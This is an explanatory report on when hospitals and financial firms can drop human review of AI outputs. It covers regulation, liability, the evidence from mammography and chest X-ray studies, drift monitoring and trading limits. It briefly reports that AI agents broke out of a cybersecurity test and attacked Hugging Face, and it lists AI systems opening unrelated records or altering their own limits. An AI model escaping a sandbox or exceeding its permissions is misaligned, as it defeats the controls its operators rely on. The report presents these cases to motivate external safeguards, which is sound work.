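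These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The device regulation applies in the meantime. In December 2025 the European Commission also proposed changes to the device rules that would exempt medical devices from most of the AI Act's direct requirements, so manufacturers cannot be sure that Article 14 will ever apply to them in its present form.

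Two other EU provisions could affect unsupervised use sooner. Since 2018 the General Data Protection Regulation has restricted decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. When such decisions use health data, they need the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Whether clearing an X-ray is such a decision is debatable, but a hospital would be unwise to assume it isn't. From August 2026, the AI Act requires publishers to disclose that AI wrote a text on a matter of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. This rule could apply to published financial memos.

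### Who pays for an error

If an AI report misses a tumour, a patient in the United States could sue the radiologist for negligence, the hospital for choosing or supervising the system badly, or the manufacturer for selling a defective product. If no radiologist was involved, the claim would probably fall on the hospital or the manufacturer.

How liability divides between the manufacturer and the hospital depends a good deal on the product's intended use. If a hospital used DeepHealth's software without a radiologist, the manufacturer could point out that it had sold the product for use with one, and the hospital would have to defend its own decision. If the manufacturer had sold the product for autonomous use, it could not blame a doctor, since none was meant to be involved. It would also find it harder to argue, as manufacturers commonly do in American courts, that it had adequately warned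 the doctor, who was responsible for passing the warnings on. This may be one reason the maker of LumineticsCore accepts liability by contract. A 510(k) clearance gives manufacturers little protection from such claims. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court allowed a patient to sue over a device that had reached the market by this route.

Few courts have ruled on AI misreadings of medical images, so researchers have asked mock jurors. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) gave more than 1,300 American adults a description of a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or lung cancer. In the brain-bleed case, 50% sided with the patient when AI had also missed the bleed, compared with 73% when AI had flagged it. For the lung cancer, the figures were about 64% and 79%. Telling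 participants how often the AI raised false alarms made them more lenient towards a radiologist who had overruled it, at least in the brain-bleed case.

These results give radiologists a reason to agree with AI even when they think it is wrong, because overruling it looks worse in court if they are mistaken. Agreeing for that reason would make human review less independent. The participants read short descriptions and did not deliberate as real jurors do. They also judged only a radiologist, so the experiment does not show how a jury would treat a hospital that chose not to use one.

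A new EU directive on product liability makes it easier to sue the manufacturer. It covers products sold from 9 December 2026 and explicitly treats software as a product. An injured patient has to prove a defect and the harm it caused, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the technology makes one excessively difficult to prove. The directive covers injury, property damage and data loss, but not purely financial losses. A patient harmed by a false all-clear could sue under it, while an investor who lost money on a false revenue figure would have to rely on contract, negligence or securities law.

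Firms have had little success in blaming their software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its website chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and ordered it to pay about C$812 to a passenger the chatbot had misled about a discount. The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, but the same argument would probably fail for a bank whose chatbot misstated a fee. Two regulators, the OCC and MAS, also hold institutions accountable for AI that another company built. According to The National Law Review, this includes a model hidden inside a vendor's product.

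A mistaken trade also raises the question of whether the other side can keep its profit. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), two parties' software had traded on a cryptocurrency exchange at about 250 times the market price, and the exchange had reversed the trades. Singapore's Court of Appeal held that the exchange had no right to do so. The court asked what the programmer had known when writing the trading software, and found no intention to exploit a mistake. That test was workable because the software followed fixed rules. No programmer decides how a language model will respond to a particular price, so a court would have to look elsewhere, perhaps at the person who wrote the agent's instructions or left it running.

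Insurance may not cover the loss. American Banker cites a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and MIT, which found that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025 and that standard policies leave significant gaps. The percentage is large partly because there must have been few such lawsuits in 2021. A policy written for staff mistakes may exclude an output that no employee saw, so a firm should agree its cover with its insurer before it removes the reviewer.

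## Monitoring and limits once no one reviews each output

A reviewer who reads every output may notice when a system starts to make more mistakes. A hospital or firm that removes the reviewer needs another way to detect drift, which happens when performance shifts after release because the inputs, equipment, markets or model have changed. It also needs limits on how much harm the system can do before anyone notices. Breast screening is the most detailed example so far, because Vara's software is now certified to clear some mammograms alone.

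### Vara's monitoring system

Vara announced European certification for its breast-screening software in September 2026. The software may report an exam as normal without a radiologist reading it if it classifies the exam as clearly normal. At least one radiologist reads each of the remaining exams. According to Constantin (2026), in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*, the certificate covers only organised screening programmes, not women with symptoms.

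A separate system called ATMON supervises the software. According to the company, ATMON sets an operating point for each screening site, then tracks changes in the mammography equipment, the health of the computer system and daily performance signals. In a post for Vara, the chief executive also lists the cancer detection rate and the recall rate, which is the share of women called back for further tests. When signals move outside set limits, ATMON returns the site to full reading by radiologists.

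Vara's announcements don't give those limits, the share of exams that the software clears in this mode, the number of cancers it misses or the name of the notified body that certified it. The limits determine how long a fault can last. If a system checked five signals a day at each of 50 sites and set every limit two standard deviations from the usual value, about 11 of the 250 daily checks would raise a false alarm by chance. At three standard deviations, there would be about two false alarms every three days, but a real fault could go unnoticed for longer.

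The announcements don't explain what happens to exams that the software cleared between the start of a fault and the alarm. Returning to human reading protects only the women screened afterwards. Radiologists could reread the earlier images, which are still in the archive, and a programme should plan for these rereads before it launches.

No screening programme appears to have started using Vara's autonomous mode. The company offers it across Europe, subject to national guidelines, but its chief executive wrote that programmes would not adopt it "tomorrow". Germany's programme, the company's main market, requires two radiologists to read each mammogram.

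### What PRAIM tested

Vara cites PRAIM as important evidence for the certification, but PRAIM tested AI that supported radiologists, not AI reading exams alone. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) analysed 461,818 women screened at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read every exam, and each chose whether to use Vara's software. The software tagged unsuspicious exams as normal and warned radiologists if they had judged an exam normal that it rated highly suspicious.

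The adjusted detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women where at least one radiologist used the software and 5.7 where neither did. The raw rates were 6.4 and 6.0, and they needed adjusting because some radiologists used the software mainly for exams tagged as normal. Stefan Bunk, who co-wrote the paper, is Vara's chief technology officer.

The data also show roughly what would happen if nobody read the tagged exams. The software tagged 262,055 exams, or 56.7%, as normal. Radiologists found cancer in 45 of these, about one in 5,800, which was 1.6% of all the cancers found. Reading the tagged exams led to 3,067 recalls, or 68 for each cancer found, compared with about 7 in the study as a whole.

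Eisemann and colleagues recalculated the results as if no one had read the tagged exams. The detection rate with AI was still 16.7% higher than without it, and the recall rate was 15% lower. But the higher detection rate came mostly from the warnings, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Leaving the tagged exams unread would have missed 20 cancers in the AI group.

The figure of 45 may also be too low. Radiologists found cancer in one in 4,300 tagged exams when neither of the two reading an exam used the software, but in one in 7,700 when at least one did. The tag may have made them less attentive, although their choice of which exams to read with the software could also explain the difference. Neither figure includes cancers that everyone missed.

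In the earlier cost condition, p × r × H < c, the share of exams in which a reader catches an error is p × r, which here is one in 5,800. If reading an exam costs $10 (an invented figure), dropping the reading is worthwhile only if a delayed diagnosis does less than about $58,000 of harm. Avoiding false alarms would raise that limit somewhat. A programme that estimates a much higher harm would need a stricter operating point, at which the software clears fewer exams and misses fewer cancers.

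### Screening trials with unread images

The AITIC trial, published in March 2026, came closer to testing autonomous clearing. Transpara software scored each exam's risk from 1 to 10. The AI strategy counted exams scoring 1 to 7 as normal without a radiologist reading them, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support, according to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*. About two-thirds of the exams needed no human reading. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that cancer detection rose by 15%, but the recall rate rose by nearly as much.

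Detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000, but recalls also rose, and that increase failed the trial's non-inferiority test. Both rates rose with ordinary two-dimensional mammography and were stable with tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional image.

In AITIC, two radiologists also read every exam in the usual way, so no woman depended on the software alone. This protected the participants and let the researchers compare both strategies on the same exams. But the study does not show whether a site would notice a fault if nobody read the low-risk exams.

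Other large programmes keep a human reader for every exam. Denmark's capital region has used software since November 2021 to decide whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, according to RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload*. The Swedish MASAI trial used AI in a similar way. A British trial of 700,000 women at 30 sites is testing software as a replacement for only the second reader (Yesil, 2026, *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*).

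### Clearing normal chest X-rays

In a Danish test, ChestLink cleared only a small share of hospital X-rays. *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner and colleagues, 2023) describes the test, which used X-rays of 1,529 patients from four hospitals.

| | Abnormal X-rays | Normal X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared by ChestLink | 10 | 120 |
| Passed to a radiologist | 1,090 | 309 |

The software's sensitivity was 99.1%, and only one of the ten abnormal X-rays it cleared showed a critical finding. It correctly cleared 28% of the normal X-rays, or 7.8% of all X-rays. The hospitals' original reports had a sensitivity of 72%, but this comparison makes the software look better than it is, because the software sent more than 91% of all X-rays to a radiologist.

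Of the 130 X-rays that ChestLink cleared, 120 were normal, a precision of 92%. That is far below the 99.9% that Keen quotes from a conference speaker. The 92% is low partly because 72% of the Danish patients had an abnormal X-ray. If only 20% had one, as might happen at a general practice, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a precision of about 99%. A hospital should therefore estimate the precision for its own patients.

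A later Danish study, *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (Plesner et al., 2024), tested another product at different sensitivities. At 99.9% sensitivity, the product could clear 24.5% of the normal X-rays, and at 98% it could clear 52.7%. Clearing about twice as many normal X-rays therefore meant missing one abnormal X-ray in 50 instead of one in 1,000.

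A product designed to find disease needs particular care if a hospital uses it to clear patients. The software in *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload* scores ten abnormalities from 0 to 100. The researchers subtracted the highest score from 100 to get a normality score. Broken ribs are not among the ten abnormalities, so an X-ray showing a broken rib could still get a high normality score.

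### How new equipment shifts the scores

The threshold at which an AI recalls patients can become unsuitable even if the AI doesn't change. In *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, researchers ran a commercial AI on exams from 2016 to 2019 at a Scottish screening service that upgraded its X-ray machines' software during that period. The AI would have recalled 8% to 13% of women each month before the upgrade and 24% to 39% after it. The first human reader's recall rate barely changed. To correct the AI's rate, the researchers had to use a separate threshold for each software version, 0.27 for the old and 0.43 for the new.

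The upgrade raised the AI's scores, which in a system like Vara's would have sent more exams to radiologists. That would waste time but be safe. Lower scores would be dangerous, because the software would clear more exams, perhaps including some with cancer, without anyone looking at them.

A newer British study had a similar problem. For *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's mammography AI at 12 London sites without letting it affect patients' care. They had set the operating points using data from about 2016, but the test ran from late 2023 to early 2024, when some of the machines were newer and human readers recalled fewer women. They reviewed the results after about two weeks.

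| | First human reader | AI, first operating point | AI, adjusted operating point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1, recall rate | 3.8%, later 4.7% | 11.3% | 6.7% |
| Service 2, recall rate | 5.3%, later 4.7% | 12.3% | 10.0% |

The researchers wanted the AI's recall rate to be no more than two percentage points above the first reader's. After the adjustment, the AI's rate at the second service was still more than five points above the first reader's. The researchers found that the mix of women screened varied so much from week to week that drift was hard to detect. They call for independent monitoring platforms, whereas Vara built ATMON itself.

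### How quickly a fault would show

Some signals respond within days, but they don't measure missed cancers. One is the share of exams the software tags as normal, which averaged 57% in PRAIM. The median PRAIM site screened about 2,000 women a month, or about 470 in a typical week, so its weekly share would have a standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points. A jump to 65% would stand out within a week.

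However, this signal would not reveal a fault that affected only cancers. If the software began to clear one cancer in ten, the share of exams cleared would rise by 0.06 percentage points. The site would find about one fewer cancer a month out of the usual 12 or 13, but the monthly count already varies by three or four by chance. The shortfall would take more than two and a half years to reach twice its standard error.

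Combining data from 12 such sites would reduce this to less than three months if the fault affected all of them, as a bad model update would. Combining data would not help much with a faulty X-ray machine at a single site.

Reading a random sample of the cleared exams helps even less. If radiologists at the site read 5% of them, or about 57 a month, they would find a missed cancer about once every eight and a half years at PRAIM's rate. A better check would be to run a fixed set of confirmed cancers through the software every night and raise an alarm if it cleared one that it used to flag. This would catch a faulty update on the first night, but not a change in the X-ray machine, because the stored images were taken before the change.

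The most direct evidence of missed cancers comes last, from interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds after a clear result. In the MASAI trial there were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, according to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026). These results are reassuring about AI-supported reading, but they appeared in January 2026, about three years after the trial finished enrolling women, which would have been far too late to stop a fault. A programme therefore needs fast signals that can trigger a return to human reading, as well as slower evidence to check whether those signals were good enough.

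### What reports and trades lack

A system that clears mammograms is comparatively easy to monitor because it does the same task every time and gives a score that a site can track. The site can also check its decisions against later diagnoses.

| | Clearing a mammogram | Writing an X-ray report | Making a trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Fixed: is this exam clearly normal? | Open: what does the image show? | Changes with the client, the asset and the day |
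| Score | One number per exam, comparable over time unless equipment or the model changes | No single number covers every statement and omission | A forecast, if there is one, says little about a single trade |
| Later outcome | A biopsy, an interval cancer or the next screening exam | Known for some findings, but rarely for every sentence | Profit or loss, which depends heavily on luck |

A hospital could recover some of this for written reports by using software to extract fixed answers from them, such as whether each report mentions a collapsed lung. It could then compare the share of reports that mention one with the share in earlier months. If the share fell by half, somebody should investigate. But the share would stay the same if the model began to name the wrong lung, so radiologists would still have to read a sample of the reports alongside the images.

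Financial memos are easier to monitor than X-ray reports because a firm can check a random sample against the filings the same day. Trading can't be checked as quickly, because the account balance is a poor measure of whether the trading agent has become worse.

### Limits outside the trading model

Because profits give such poor warning, a firm has to limit the damage directly. It can let the model only propose orders, while separate software holds the account's credentials and decides whether to send them to the market. The firm must not rely on the model to respect its own permissions, because the evaluation organisation METR reported that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

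The limits should cover different ways of losing money. The amounts below are invented, for an account of $10,000.

| Limit | Example | Loss it reduces | Loss it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order size | $500 per order | One order with an extra zero | Hundreds of small mistaken orders |
| Number of orders | 10 a day | A program that keeps repeating an order | One bad purchase |
| Position | 5% in any company, no borrowing | The collapse of one company | A fall across the whole market |
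| Daily loss | Stop at 3% | Further trading on a bad day | A sharp fall before the market opens |

A loss limit takes effect only after the customer has lost money, and the price may have fallen well past the limit before the shares can be sold. The position limit caps in advance how much the customer can lose on any one company. If that company's shares become worthless overnight, the customer loses about 5% of the account, whatever the loss limit is.

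The SEC's market access rule requires brokers to have automatic controls, including preset credit or capital limits. With narrow exceptions, brokers must manage these controls directly and exclusively, so customers can't switch them off for their own trading programs.

Knight Capital's loss in 2012 shows what can happen when a firm sets a limit but doesn't enforce it automatically. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, a technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. An old function on that server began sending orders without tracking whether customers' orders were already complete. A cap on the size of each order would have done little because there were millions of orders. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it, and the firm built up positions worth billions.

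Before the market opened, an internal system also sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but the firm had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. While trying to fix the problem, staff made it worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked.

A stop switch lets the firm halt trading without first finding the cause of the problem. It should block new orders and cancel pending ones through the separate software, so that it works even if the model doesn't respond. It should not automatically sell everything the client owns, because a hurried sale can turn a software fault into a large loss. The firm needs someone on duty with the authority to use the switch, and should test it regularly.

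### Releasing a system in stages

Vara moved to autonomous clearing in steps. It has tracked its software in clinical use since 2019, when the software supported radiologists. In October 2025 the software gained certification as an independent second reader, according to Dr. Web's *Erkennt KI Brustkrebs besser als zwei Radiologen*. Vara says regulators also recognised its monitoring system at that stage. Eleven months later, the software gained certification to clear exams on its own.

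A silent test is a good way to begin. The one in London exposed the unsuitable operating points before they could affect any woman's care. A trading agent can likewise start by proposing orders that nobody executes. A person could then approve each real order, and later the agent could trade alone in a small account with tight limits. The firm should raise those limits only if the agent meets conditions set beforehand, such as proposing 3,000 orders, none of which breaks a client's instructions.

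A good record with a $10,000 account does not justify a limit of $10 million. Larger orders move prices, and a fault costs a thousand times as much. Each increase therefore needs its own test period.

### When to restore approval of every output

Some events should return a system to per-output approval at once, before anyone has shown that it caused harm.

| Signal | In medical imaging | In finance |
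|---|---|---|
| The model, prompt or threshold changes | The manufacturer updates the AI | A provider replaces the model behind an agent |
| Inputs change | The hospital upgrades its scanner software | A data supplier changes its format |
| Unfamiliar cases arrive | A programme begins inviting younger women | A banking crisis begins |
| Outputs shift | The share of exams cleared leaves its usual range | The number of flagged claims or orders leaves its usual range |
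| A known case fails | The software clears a confirmed cancer | A check misses a planted error |
| A serious error comes to light | A patient has a cancer that was visible on a cleared exam | A published memo turns a loss into a profit |
| The system exceeds its permissions | It opens records unrelated to its task | It tries to change its own trading limits |
| Monitoring fails | Equipment data stop arriving | The record of orders is incomplete |

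A model update belongs on the list even if the developer calls it an improvement. An update can raise average accuracy and still make the system worse at one rare finding or one kind of calculation. The AI models in PRAIM changed three times during the study, so its results come from several versions. A firm that uses a language model over the internet should ask the provider to keep a fixed version available and run its own test cases daily in case the model changes without notice. After an update, the new version can run alongside the approved one, without its outputs being used, until it passes those tests.

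Restoring human approval of each output also requires enough people to review them. If software clears 57% of mammograms and two radiologists read each of the others, returning to double reading for all mammograms multiplies the number of readings by 2.3. A screening programme can postpone some appointments while it finds more readers, and a trading firm can leave orders unsent. An emergency department can't postpone its X-rays, so it needs radiologists on call before it lets software clear any of them.
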